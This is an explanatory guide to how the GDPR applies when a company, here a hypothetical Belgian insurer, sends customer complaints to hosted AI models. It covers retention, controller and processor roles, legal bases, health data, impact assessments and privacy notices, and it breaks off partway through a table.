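# Data protection law for companies that send personal data to hosted AI models

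## What happens to personal data when a company calls a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on another organisation's computers. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and customers usually connect through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive an answer. Much of that text is about people. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. It covers all processing of that information by automated means, including sending it to a language model in a prompt.

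A hypothetical Belgian insurer receives 40,000 customer complaints a month, and its software sends each one to an American provider's model. The model returns a short summary and an urgency rating, which the complaints staff use to decide what to open first. Some complaints mention illness. The insurer didn't ask for this information, but people disputing a claim tend to include it, and the free-text field accepts whatever they type.

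### The path of one complaint

Suppose a policyholder complains that her insurer has refused to pay for physiotherapy after a back operation, and signs the letter with her name and policy number. The insurer's software creates a prompt by placing her letter below a fixed instruction (summarise this, then rate its urgency from one to five). A programmer might also attach her customer file or earlier letters to try to improve the summary. Everything in the prompt leaves the company, whether or not the task requires it.

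A company may make an extra copy of personal data before sending any to the model's provider. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) advises companies that deploy a model to log the queries they send, so that they can spot attacks such as text crafted to override the model's instructions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, commissioned the guide from an outside expert, Isabel Barbera, and warns that it does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. Logging queries is sensible security, but it also gives the insurer another store of complaints to protect.

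The prompt then travels to the provider under encryption. This protects it from eavesdroppers on the way, but the provider can still read it because the model computes on readable text. Sometimes another company decrypts the prompt. For requests to its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. This makes Cloudflare a sub-processor, a further company that handles part of the work.

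On the provider's machines, software splits the text into tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model generates an answer using its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Answering does not change the weights, so the policyholder's name could enter them only if someone kept a copy of her letter and used it in a later training run. The summary and the new urgency rating are also information about her. Either may be wrong, and the summary may state an illness that she only hinted at.

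In the simplest case that would be the end of it at the provider's side. Usually something stays behind.

Of the data left over from a call, the prompt cache is kept for the shortest time. The insurer sends the same instruction 1,333 times a day, so keeping the intermediate numbers that the model computed for it saves work. The cache can also include numbers computed from the complaint. OpenAI may keep these numbers for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machine that ran the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company holds them in memory for the lifetime of the cache and does not count this as storing prompts. Numbers computed from a named person's letter may well still be information about her, so a careful customer treats the cache as a temporary copy of her data.

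Abuse-monitoring logs are copies of prompts and answers that a provider keeps to detect misuse. By default, OpenAI creates these logs for API use generally, includes the results of its automatic classifiers, and normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic does not retain the content of conversations by default, except for material that its safety systems flag and conversations with what it calls Covered Models, which are capable enough that it requires 30-day retention. Claude Fable 5.2 is a Covered Model.

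Providers also store application state, which is data kept so that a feature works. OpenAI offers two main ways to request a text summary. The chat completions endpoint ordinarily keeps no application state apart from the cache, while the Responses endpoint stores the response for at least 30 days unless the programmer switches storage off. Two programmers could therefore build the same complaint summariser and leave quite different amounts of customer data with the provider, without either having thought about data protection. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Since the insurer can wait for its answers, it might send the day's complaints overnight as a batch, and Anthropic has to store them to process it.

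To get the urgency rating back in a fixed format, the insurer's software can send a schema, a description of the fields the answer must contain. Anthropic caches schemas separately from messages and, in its rules for American health data, tells customers to keep patient information out of them because they do not get the same protection as messages. OpenAI classes schemas as system data, which may leave the region the customer selected. Field names such as "summary" and "urgency" are safe to include in a schema, but a patient's name is not.

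A model can also send text to outside tools, for instance through MCP servers, which connect the model to another company's software or data. That company's retention rules apply to whatever the server receives, and neither provider's arrangements for deleting data cover it. A summariser needs no outside tools, so the insurer can leave them off.

OpenAI lets authorised employees open stored API data when they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and also gives access to specialised outside contractors, according to a copy of its statement captured in July 2026 and held by ConductAtlas. Microsoft says its staff also analyse prompts and answers from models on its Azure cloud for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Most complaints about a late payment will presumably pass through unread. Classifiers are most likely to flag letters in which a desperate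 policyholder threatens to harm himself or a claims handler, which are also the letters he would least want a stranger to read.

Stored text carries risks even if no employee reads it. The guide written for the EDPB warns that logs accumulated over time can reveal patterns about individuals that no single query would, and that intruders can access the logs. It cites a case in which the security firm Wiz found an exposed database of the Chinese provider DeepSeek that contained chat histories.

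### The GDPR's terms, applied to the complaint

Article 4 of the regulation, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) reproduces in *CHAPTER I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Indirect identification is enough, so deleting the policyholder's name but leaving her policy number changes little. If the insurer replaces both with a code and keeps the key elsewhere, under safeguards, it has what Article 4 calls pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately.

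These definitions may change under a proposed reform of the GDPR. The EU's member states announced their position on the reform in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and to clarify both pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, so the current text still applies.

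Processing means practically anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, transmitting and erasing it. Every step on the complaint's path, including the final deletion, is therefore processing. The definition sets no minimum duration, so holding the letter in a model's memory for two seconds is also processing.

The controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer appears to be the controller, since it chose to have complaints summarised and chose the tool, and the provider appears to be its processor. The provider's role is less clear if it also uses the text for its own purposes. Because the insurer is established in Belgium, the GDPR applies to this processing wherever the model runs.

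Certain kinds of data get stricter treatment. Article 9, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, prohibits the processing of what the GDPR calls special categories:

- data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership;
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone;
- data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The prohibition has ten exceptions, including explicit consent. Health data include information about care that reveals a person's condition, so the policyholder's mention of physiotherapy brings her letter under Article 9 even if she never names a diagnosis. The insurer also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, as it does for every complaint.

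Having a legal basis is only the start. Article 5 sets principles that bind a controller at every step:

| Principle | What it asks of the insurer |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal basis for sending complaints to the provider, and be open with policyholders about it |
| Purpose limitation | Use complaints for the purpose that brought them in, and for nothing incompatible with it |
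| Data minimisation | Put into the prompt only what a summary and a rating require |
| Accuracy | Take reasonable steps to correct a summary that gets the facts wrong |
| Storage limitation | Keep no identifiable copy for longer than its purpose requires |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect the text against loss, damage and unauthorised access |
| Accountability | Be able to prove all of this |

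The last row matters even for an insurer that sends very little data. If the insurer has no record of deciding what to send, it still has a problem under Article 5.

### Who enforces this, and what a violation can cost

Each EU member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public regulator. When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment normally leads, so the Belgian authority would lead for an insurer run from Belgium. A policyholder who lives in France can still complain to the French authority. Authorities can order a company to limit or stop its processing, as the Italian authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. Such an order could do more damage than a fine to a firm that relies on a model to handle complaints.

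Article 83, which appears in the CNPD's *CHAPTER VIII*, sets two ceilings for fines. The lower one is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. It applies to violations of Articles 8, 11, 25 to 39, 42 and 43, which include the rules on the contract with a processor (Article 28), security (32), notification of breaches (33 and 34) and the impact assessment, a written risk analysis (35). The upper one is €20 million or 4% of that turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to violations of the principles and legal bases (Articles 5, 6, 7 and 9), people's rights over their data (12 to 22) and the rules on transfers out of the EU (44 to 49), and to disobeying an authority's order.

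In both cases the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. If the insurer has a turnover of €2 billion, it faces a fine of up to €40 million for a missing impact assessment and up to €80 million for sending health data without a valid exception. If linked operations break several provisions, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. Actual fines depend on the circumstances, including negligence, the number of people affected and the kind of data. The last two would count against the insurer because it has tens of thousands of letters, some about illness.

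Fines go to the state, but the policyholder can claim compensation for herself under Article 82, including for non-financial damage. If a controller and a processor share responsibility, each is liable to her for the whole amount, and they divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

### Four routes to the same model

So far the insurer has used an API. Its staff could reach much the same model in other ways. The law treats these routes differently because they come under different contracts, which give the customer different degrees of control over the data.

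The worst way to send personal data to a hosted model is through a consumer chatbot account. If an employee pastes a complaint into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, the only agreement in place is between the employee and the provider. The insurer has no data processing agreement, the contract that Article 28 requires between controller and processor, and probably doesn't know that the data was sent. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity does not apply, because handling complaints is work. Providers also make weaker commitments for consumer accounts. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises not to train on customers' data by default for its business products and API, but it does not list consumer accounts. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans from zero data retention, an arrangement under which, with some exceptions, it does not store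 prompts and answers after responding.

A business chatbot subscription looks almost the same on screen as a consumer one, but the company signs the contract and controls who has access. OpenAI applies the same set of commitments to these subscriptions and its API. Anthropic, however, offers zero data retention for much of its API but not for its Team and Enterprise chat interfaces. Business subscriptions also have a practical weakness that no contract can fix, because employees decide each time what to paste into the chatbot.

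With a direct API, which the insurer uses, that decision is written into the software. If an engineer changes the program to strip out policy numbers, the change applies to all 40,000 complaints a month. But a careless default also affects all of them, and the insurer has to secure the connection itself.

A customer can also buy the model from a cloud company that resells it, in which case the model's maker may never see the text. In a November 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft promises that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, which made the models. For Claude, the processor depends on the product. Anthropic names itself as the processor for Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, while on Amazon Bedrock the processor is the cloud provider. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic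 manages and another that Google manages, and the processor changes accordingly. A customer using Claude on Google Cloud therefore needs to know which version it has to identify the processor.

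## Working out who is controller and who is processor

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, which must have a legal basis, inform people, answer their requests and report breaches to the authority. A processor has fewer duties, such as keeping records, securing the data and following the controller's instructions. The insurer therefore has to know who holds which role before it can work out its duties for the complaints. Roles are difficult to assign with hosted models because one company can hold both, for different operations on the same letter.

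### Who decides the purpose and the essential means

Under Article 4(7), a controller may determine the purposes and means of the processing alone or jointly with others. Under Article 4(8), a processor must be a separate entity from the controller, so the insurer's own IT department cannot be its processor, but a sister company in the same group can.

The main guide to these definitions is the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). They are not legally binding, but the insurer would be unwise to ignore them because the authorities that would investigate it sit on the Board.

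The purpose is the reason for the processing, and only a controller can decide it. The means are the way of achieving that purpose. According to the EDPB, the controller must decide the essential means (which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who may have access), but a processor may decide practical matters such as hardware, software and detailed security measures. If an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much and how long to keep the records, the payroll company can choose its own software and still be a processor.

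For the summary and the rating, the insurer is the controller and the provider is its processor. The insurer decided to have complaints summarised and rated so that its staff could open the urgent ones first, and it decided which letters to send. The provider built the model and runs the machines. Although a different model could rank the same letters differently, a processor may choose the software without becoming a controller. In this case, the insurer picked the model and wrote the instruction, including the scale from one to five.

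Retention and access are both essential means, yet the provider's defaults largely determine how long a log is kept and which employees can open it. According to the EDPB, a provider may offer a ready-made service on terms it alone wrote, as long as the customer receives a detailed description and makes the final decision to accept it. One of the EDPB's examples is a cloud storage company that offers every customer the same service on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The company is a processor provided that it stores the data only for its customers and not for its own purposes.

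In another example, the customer has to do more. A municipality that puts school data into a standard worldwide cloud service must make sure that the provider follows the municipality's own instructions on storage periods and deletion, whatever the service normally offers. An insurer that has a 30-day log because nobody looked at the settings has not met this requirement.

A company can be a controller or processor without knowing that personal data is involved. The EDPB treats a hosting company as a processor even if it never finds out whether the files on its servers contain personal data. A customer can likewise be a controller without seeing the personal data or intending to collect any. The insurer is still responsible for health data that policyholders volunteered.

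### When the contract gives the wrong answer

The parties cannot choose their roles by agreement. A contract is useful evidence of who decides what, and the parties may rely on it if nothing contradicts it. But a company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. Otherwise, as the EDPB points out, companies could allocate responsibility as they saw fit.

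Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing is treated as a controller for that processing. For example, a marketing firm might agree to advertise to a client's customers as the client's processor, but also use the customer list to develop its own business. In the EDPB's analysis, the firm infringes the GDPR and becomes a controller for the additional use, but remains a processor for the advertising. A model provider that trained on the insurer's complaints for its own benefit would also be pursuing its own purpose.

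A missing contract doesn't change the roles either. The provider can still be a processor in fact, but both companies then violate Article 28 and an authority can fine both. A small customer that accepts the provider's terms and uses the service takes on full responsibility for complying with the GDPR, even if it had no power to negotiate. This is harsh, though the customer can still choose another provider.

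### When two companies are controllers together

Under Article 26, two or more controllers that together determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who is responsible for what and make the essence of that arrangement available to the people whose data they process, who can exercise their rights against any of the controllers.

Two companies can be joint controllers without making a decision together, if their separate decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen without both. The EDPB takes this from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the administrator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, because it had set parameters for its target audience. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a retailer that put Facebook's Like button on its website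 was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. The retailer was not responsible for later operations that Facebook alone decided on.

Buying access to a model does not by itself make the insurer a joint controller with the provider. A provider that is only paid for its service has no purpose of its own for processing the complaints, and a commercial benefit alone does not give it one. If the insurer and the provider agreed to build a complaints model from the letters and both use it, they would probably be joint controllers for that project.

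### The roles on each route

If an employee of the insurer pastes a complaint letter into a personal chatbot account, the insurer is still the controller for that use of the letter, because the EDPB presumes that what employees do within an organisation's activities happens under its control. An employee who took letters to set up his own business would be a controller himself. The chatbot provider is unlikely to be the insurer's processor, because it has no agreement with the insurer and takes no instructions from it. It is more likely a controller in its own right.

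A provider's role can vary by activity, even for a private user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) applies to people on individual plans who publish a website with ChatGPT. Under the addendum, OpenAI is a processor for the personal data the site collects from its visitors, but the agreement excludes the prompts and files the user provides while building the site.

The contractual roles are simpler for business subscriptions and direct API access. In its data processing agreement for business customers, OpenAI (2025) calls itself a processor and agrees to process customer data only to deliver its services. The Belgian insurer would sign with OpenAI Ireland Ltd. The insurer's documented instructions include whatever it selects in the service's configuration tools, and it is responsible for choosing lawful settings. So a programmer who changes a retention setting is giving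 a legal instruction on the insurer's behalf, perhaps without realising it.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) also makes the customer the controller and Anthropic its processor. For the Team and Enterprise chat plans, Anthropic says this is because the customer chooses the members and can export what its users submit.

On cloud platforms, the company that operates the service is usually the processor. A reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes the service provider as processor and the customer as controller for Azure OpenAI, but such a reply does not replace the contract. For Claude, the processor is Anthropic on some platforms and the cloud company on others, such as Amazon Bedrock.

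Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to a customer's prompts and answers on Bedrock. For Covered Models such as Claude Fable 5.2, however, the same terms provide that Anthropic will process inputs, outputs and other data about their use as the customer's processor. AWS's *Data retention* says that the content stays within AWS and does not go to the model's maker. The two documents may be compatible if Anthropic receives only usage figures, or if the clause covers a kind of sharing that does not happen at present. An insurer that wants to use Fable 5.2 on Bedrock should ask which explanation is correct before it records who its processors are.

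### Account and usage data

A provider also holds information about the people who use its service, including engineers' names and email addresses, invoices, login records and request counts. It is probably a controller for much of this. The EDPB says an email company is normally a controller for the traffic and billing data it needs to run its service, while the sender is the controller for personal data in the message. A model provider similarly decides for itself which billing records it needs.

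The data processing agreements do not always make clear which personal data they cover. Anthropic's agreement covers personal data "submitted through the Services", which fits personal data in a prompt, such as a complaint, better than personal data on an invoice. OpenAI's agreement defines customer data as personal data that OpenAI processes on the customer's behalf. This definition is circular because it excludes any data that OpenAI processes for itself, and the customer still has to find out which data those are.

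Mistral AI, a French provider, is more explicit. The March 2026 version of its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) describes the company as a controller when it turns usage events and performance and billing figures into statistics for its own business. These statistics exclude prompts and answers. The addendum also lists users' account data among the data Mistral handles as a processor, so it can hold both roles for information about the same engineer. Mistral reissued the agreement in July, mainly to add headings and a table of contents, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

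For the insurer, these data mostly concern its own staff and are much less risky than the complaints. But if a programmer labels each request with a policy number, the usage records will also contain data about policyholders.

### Whose purpose does misuse monitoring serve?

Providers scan prompts for misuse, keep some, and let employees or contractors read some of those they keep. OpenAI and Anthropic call themselves processors for customers' data and make no exception for this monitoring. The hardest question about roles is whether they are right to call themselves processors when they monitor prompts. The answer matters most for letters that mention illness or contain threats.

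The argument that the provider is a controller starts with the purposes for which it uses the data. OpenAI's services agreement lets it use customer content as necessary to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, while its data processing agreement mentions only delivering the services. Listing policy enforcement separately suggests that it is not simply part of providing the service.

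Other companies also monitor for violations of rules that the customer did not write. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* explains that Microsoft looks for use that might violate its own code of conduct. On Bedrock, Amazon looks for violations of its own terms or those of the company that made the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Suppose a policyholder writes that he will burn down his insurer's local branch. The insurer reads the message to protect its staff, while the provider reads it to find out whether someone is using its model to plan arson, so the two companies have different purposes for reading the same sentence.

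The provider also decides some of the essential means. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. After the contract ends, it may keep customer data where necessary "to combat harmful use of the Services". Article 28 requires a processor to delete or return the data at that point, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to store them. A provider's wish to combat misuse does not meet that exception, and since the insurer no longer receives any service, it is hard to see how Anthropic could still be keeping the complaints on its behalf. Keeping data after the contract ends is probably the best evidence that at least part of the monitoring serves the provider's own purpose.

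Mistral AI accepts that it is a controller for automated moderation, which includes misuse monitoring on its API unless the customer has zero data retention. Mistral's description of its own role is no more conclusive than OpenAI's, because a company's legal role depends on the facts. But Mistral's position shows that a provider can offer much the same kind of service without claiming to be a processor when it monitors for misuse.

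On the other side, one can argue that monitoring is part of the secure service the customer bought. Article 32 obliges processors to protect the data they handle, and a provider that can't recognise a stolen API key or an attack on its systems will struggle to do this. Anthropic's description of the processing includes maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity of the Services". A customer who accepts this description is instructing the provider to monitor. The EDPB's examples allow both standard services and terms written by one side, so giving every customer the same monitoring doesn't by itself make the provider a controller.

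Before a customer can use Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, it must select a mode that allows Amazon to keep prompts and answers for human review. AWS tells customers that by selecting this mode, "you are explicitly instructing us to retain your inputs and outputs". It also says that Anthropic, the model's maker, requires this review as a condition of access. So the insurer would be instructing Amazon to carry out a review that Anthropic wants.

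The customer has a real choice about giving the instruction. Requests to the model fail until the customer gives it, and a customer that objects can use another Claude model, such as Opus 4.8, for which Amazon keeps nothing. But the instruction shows only that the customer approved the processing. A company that knowingly hands data to another controller also approves, so approval doesn't establish whose purpose the processing serves.

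It is not obvious whether policyholders are better protected when the AI provider is a processor or a controller. A processor may use their letters only as the insurer instructs, while a controller may use them for its own purposes but must inform policyholders, answer their requests and have its own legal basis. That legal basis is hard for a company to establish when it has never dealt with the policyholders. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* gives performance of the contract with the user as the basis for moderation and misuse monitoring. A policyholder whose letter appears in the insurer's prompt has no contract with Mistral, so this basis cannot cover her data. If the letter contains health data, such as a mention of her back operation, Mistral would also need an exception under Article 9.

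Regulators' guidance does not settle the dispute. The EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020 predate ChatGPT and contain no example about AI misuse monitoring. During the consultation on the draft, *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. According to a commentary on the draft in the National Law Review, the category of processor was continuing to narrow and more companies were being treated as joint controllers. Neither was about language models, but both addressed the central issue in this dispute.

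The most convincing answer treats each kind of monitoring separately. When a provider blocks an attack or notices a stolen key, it protects the customer's data and can reasonably claim to act as a processor. When it checks letters against its own usage policy, and especially when it keeps the flagged ones for years, it looks more like a controller. If so, the insurer might share responsibility for submitting the letters to that monitoring, as the retailer did in *Fashion ID*, but not for what the provider alone later decides to do with them.

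Until an authority or court decides, the insurer should plan for the possibility that the provider is a separate controller. It can record why it thinks the provider is a processor, and also check whether it could lawfully disclose the letters to the provider as a separate controller. It can also reduce the number of letters affected by choosing a model and an arrangement that leave fewer of them with the provider.

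### Vendors, chains and products built on someone else's model

Many insurers would buy finished complaints software instead of writing their own. The vendor might run it on a cloud platform that hosts another company's model. If these companies act only on the insurer's instructions, the vendor is the insurer's processor and the cloud company is a sub-processor. The model's maker is also a sub-processor if it handles the letters. The insurer remains the controller however long the chain gets. Under Article 28, the insurer must authorise the sub-processors in writing, and the vendor is liable to the insurer for their failures.

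Providers' standard agreements don't always fit a chain like this. OpenAI's terms for transfers from the United Kingdom cover a customer that is itself a processor, in which case OpenAI is a sub-processor. Anthropic's agreement includes transfer clauses for the same situation but states elsewhere that the customer is the controller. That statement is wrong for a vendor that uses Claude only to process an insurer's complaints. The vendor is still a processor, because the facts determine its role even when the contract says otherwise.

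The European Commission, for example, runs a tool called GPT@EC that gives its staff and other EU bodies access to language models. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* lists the Ombudsman as controller, the Commission's IT department as processor and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI as an authorised sub-processor. EU bodies follow a separate data protection regulation, but it has the same roles.

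The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also uses GPT@EC. Its own notice (EDPS, 2026) gives the IT department two roles. The department is a processor for making the tool available to EDPS staff, and a separate controller for the login system and for certain activities that the Commission records itself. The notice lists both Azure OpenAI and Mistral AI under processors.

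A company that builds a product on someone else's model must also work out its own role. A vendor of complaints software is a processor while it handles complaint letters for an insurer, but if it reuses the letters to improve its product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use. A start-up that sells policyholders an app for drafting complaints is a controller from the beginning, because it decides why and how to process their data. The model provider is then normally the start-up's processor.

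Joint controllership is more likely when a vendor adds its own data. The EDPB gives the example of a recruitment company that searches for candidates in both its client's CVs and its own database. The two are joint controllers for the matching, but the recruiter alone is responsible for its database and the client alone for the hiring. A vendor that compared the insurer's complaints with letters from other insurers to find fraud would be in a similar position.

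For the Belgian insurer, the roles come out as follows:

| Activity | Insurer | Other companies | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising and rating complaints through a direct API | Controller | Provider is processor | Clear |
| The same task on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | Controller | Cloud company is processor | Clear, but ask about Anthropic's role for Covered Models |
| The same task on Azure OpenAI | Controller | Microsoft is processor | Clear |
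| The same task through a vendor's software | Controller | Vendor is processor; companies behind it that handle the letters are sub-processors | Clear if nobody reuses the letters |
| An employee pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot account | Controller | Provider is probably a separate controller | Insurer's role is clear |
| Billing and usage records | Controller for its own staff records | Provider is probably a separate controller | Depends on the data and the agreement |
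| Detecting stolen keys and attacks on the service | Controller | Provider is processor | Reasonable, but untested |
| Checking letters against the provider's usage policy and keeping flagged ones | Controller for sending the letters, perhaps jointly | Provider may be a controller | Disputed |
| Training a model on complaints for the provider's own benefit | Controller for any disclosure it permits | Provider is controller | Clear |

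## Finding a legal basis, assessing the risk and informing people

As controller, the insurer needs a legal basis for using a model to summarise and rate complaints. It does not need another one for sending the letters to the provider, as long as the provider acts only as its processor. The EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020 derive the lawfulness of a processor's work from the controller's activity, so no contract with the provider can make an unlawful use lawful. If the provider is a controller for some of its misuse monitoring, both companies need a separate legal basis for that part.

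### Contract, legal obligation or legitimate interests

Article 6 lists six bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Consent is awkward for a complaints department because people must be free to refuse it and can withdraw it at any time, so the insurer would need a second process for everyone who says no. Vital interests concern emergencies, and public tasks mostly belong to public bodies.

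An insurer can rely on its contract with a policyholder only for processing that is necessary to perform that contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice required such processing to be objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to the contract. Using personal data to pay a claim passes this test, because the insurer has to know whom to pay. Summarising a complaint letter with a language model fails it, because insurers answered complaints for a long time without one. Most people who complain hold a policy, but some have no contract with the insurer, such as a cyclist knocked down by a policyholder.

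A legal obligation must come from EU or national law. If insurance law requires the insurer to register and answer complaints, the insurer can rely on that law to keep and read them. It is unlikely to find a law that requires it to rate them with a model.

The best candidate for a legal basis is legitimate interests. It allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models applies the same three-step test to developing a model and to using one.

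The insurer first has to name an interest that is lawful, specific and real. Reaching urgent complaints sooner easily qualifies, and it also benefits the people who complain. Saving money can qualify too. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest may be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that passed members' data to sponsors for payment.

Necessity is harder to establish. The insurer must ask whether something less intrusive would work reasonably well. Staff could sort the letters themselves, but at three minutes each, 40,000 letters a month would take 2,000 hours, roughly the work of 13 full-time employees. A keyword filter would be cheap, but it would miss a letter from a desperate customer who used none of the expected words. A smaller model on the insurer's own machines is a more plausible alternative, and the insurer should test one before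 rejecting the idea. The insurer must also ask whether each item in the prompt is necessary. A model can rate urgency without a policy number, and attaching the whole customer file would be hard to defend.

The balance depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Someone who writes to her insurer expects its staff to read the letter and may expect software to sort it. She probably doesn't expect an employee of an American AI company to read about her back operation. Deleting the data soon and removing names can tip the balance towards the insurer. But under the EDPB's opinion, measures that the GDPR already requires, such as a data processing agreement, do not count as extra mitigation.

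For an ordinary complaint about a late payment, the insurer should pass all three steps if it writes down its reasoning before it starts. A public hospital or a tax office would need a different legal basis, because public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks.

### The extra condition for health data

In 2023, the Court of Justice confirmed in a case about a German medical service that assessed its own employee that an exception under Article 9 does not replace a legal basis under Article 6. It also held in the *Meta* case that if a company collects a mixed set of data it cannot separate, such as a complaint letter, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition.

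Explicit consent works for the web form. The insurer can explain that it uses an outside AI service, add a box for the complainant to tick, and send the letters of people who leave the box empty straight to staff. Refusing must not put them at a disadvantage, so the insurer can't simply handle their letters last. Consent doesn't cover letters sent by post, which have no box to tick, or health details about someone else, because a policyholder who describes her husband's depression can't consent on his behalf.

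Article 9 also permits processing that is necessary for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims, including in out-of-court procedures. This exception fits a dispute over payment for physiotherapy reasonably well, but a complaint about a rude telephone agent is not a legal claim just because the caller was having chemotherapy. Even in the physiotherapy dispute, the insurer would have to argue that the model's summary, and not just the letter, is necessary for dealing with the claim, and a sceptical authority might disagree.

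National law may fill part of the gap. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets insurers process health data they need to perform an insurance contract, but a Belgian insurer has to find its exception in EU or Belgian law.

None of these exceptions covers all the letters. A cautious insurer could run a filter on its own computers to pick out letters that probably contain health data. It would send those to the provider only with consent or in a genuine claims dispute, and staff would handle the other flagged letters. Article 9 still applies to the filter, since it processes the same health data, but the doubtful letters stay inside the company.

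### When an impact assessment is compulsory

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. It names three cases in which the duty always applies:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- processing special categories of data, or data about criminal offences, on a large scale;
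- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The GDPR doesn't define "large scale". Guidelines that the EDPB took over from its predecessor list nine warning signs, and a company whose processing shows two of them must usually do an assessment. The insurer's processing shows four: it scores people's letters, involves sensitive data, is done on a large scale and uses a new technology. The insurer should therefore do an assessment rather than argue that it is exempt. National authorities also publish lists of processing that always requires one.

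The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, in this case policyholders, and set out measures to address those risks. Companies tend to list risks to themselves instead, such as fines and bad press.

Suppose 800 of the month's letters are urgent and the model underrates 5% of them. Forty people a month then wait longer than they should, some of them for money to pay for treatment. The insurer can estimate the error rate by running the model on old complaints that staff have already sorted. It can then choose a safeguard, such as requiring staff to open every letter within two working days whatever its rating, and estimate the risk again.

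If the insurer has a data protection officer, it must ask the officer for advice. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected. If the risk is still high after all the measures, the insurer must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority then has eight weeks to give advice and can take six more in complex cases. The insurer should also reopen the assessment when the risk changes, for example if it switches to a Covered Model that brings 30-day retention.

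In April 2026 the EDPB published a common template for impact assessments. Article 35 sets the minimum contents of an assessment but not its format, so an older assessment is not invalid just because its format differs from the template.

### SURF's assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes, published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot carried out by the consultancy Privacy Company. Copilot is an assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It sends the user's question to a language model together with relevant emails and documents that the user has permission to open. Copilot is harder to assess than the insurer's summariser because nobody decides in advance whose data will end up in a prompt.

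Privacy Company read the contracts and Microsoft's documentation, used Copilot, examined the data traffic and made access requests. It rated four risks as high. These concerned Copilot's answers, which could contain inaccurate personal data that users might trust too readily, and the data that Microsoft collects about how people use Copilot. Microsoft had not made clear what it collected or how long it kept the data, and its replies to the access requests were incomplete. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

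Microsoft then supplied more information and made changes, and in September 2025 SURF revised its ratings. It no longer rated any risk as high and now rated two as medium. One was that answers could contain inaccurate personal data, and the other was that Microsoft kept certain usage data for 18 months. SURF dropped its advice against Copilot and recommended caution instead, leaving each institution to decide which uses to allow.

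The insurer can learn from the risks that were hard to reduce. Better documentation can clarify what a provider collects, but it can't make a model's answers accurate, so the customer has to control the risk of errors through how its staff use those answers. A company that assesses only its prompts and answers would also miss the usage data, which caused much of SURF's concern.

### What people must be told

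Under Article 13, the insurer must inform people when it collects their data. For complaints, the natural place is beside the form. The notice has to cover at least the following:

| Required information | What the insurer would write |
|---|---|
| Controller | Its own name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one |
| Purpose and legal basis | It uses an AI model to summarise complaints and find urgent ones, on the basis of legitimate interests, with the exception it relies on for health data |
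| Legitimate interest | Reaching urgent complaints first |
| Recipients | The AI provider, by name or at least by category |
| Transfers outside the EU | Whether letters go to the United States, and under which safeguard |
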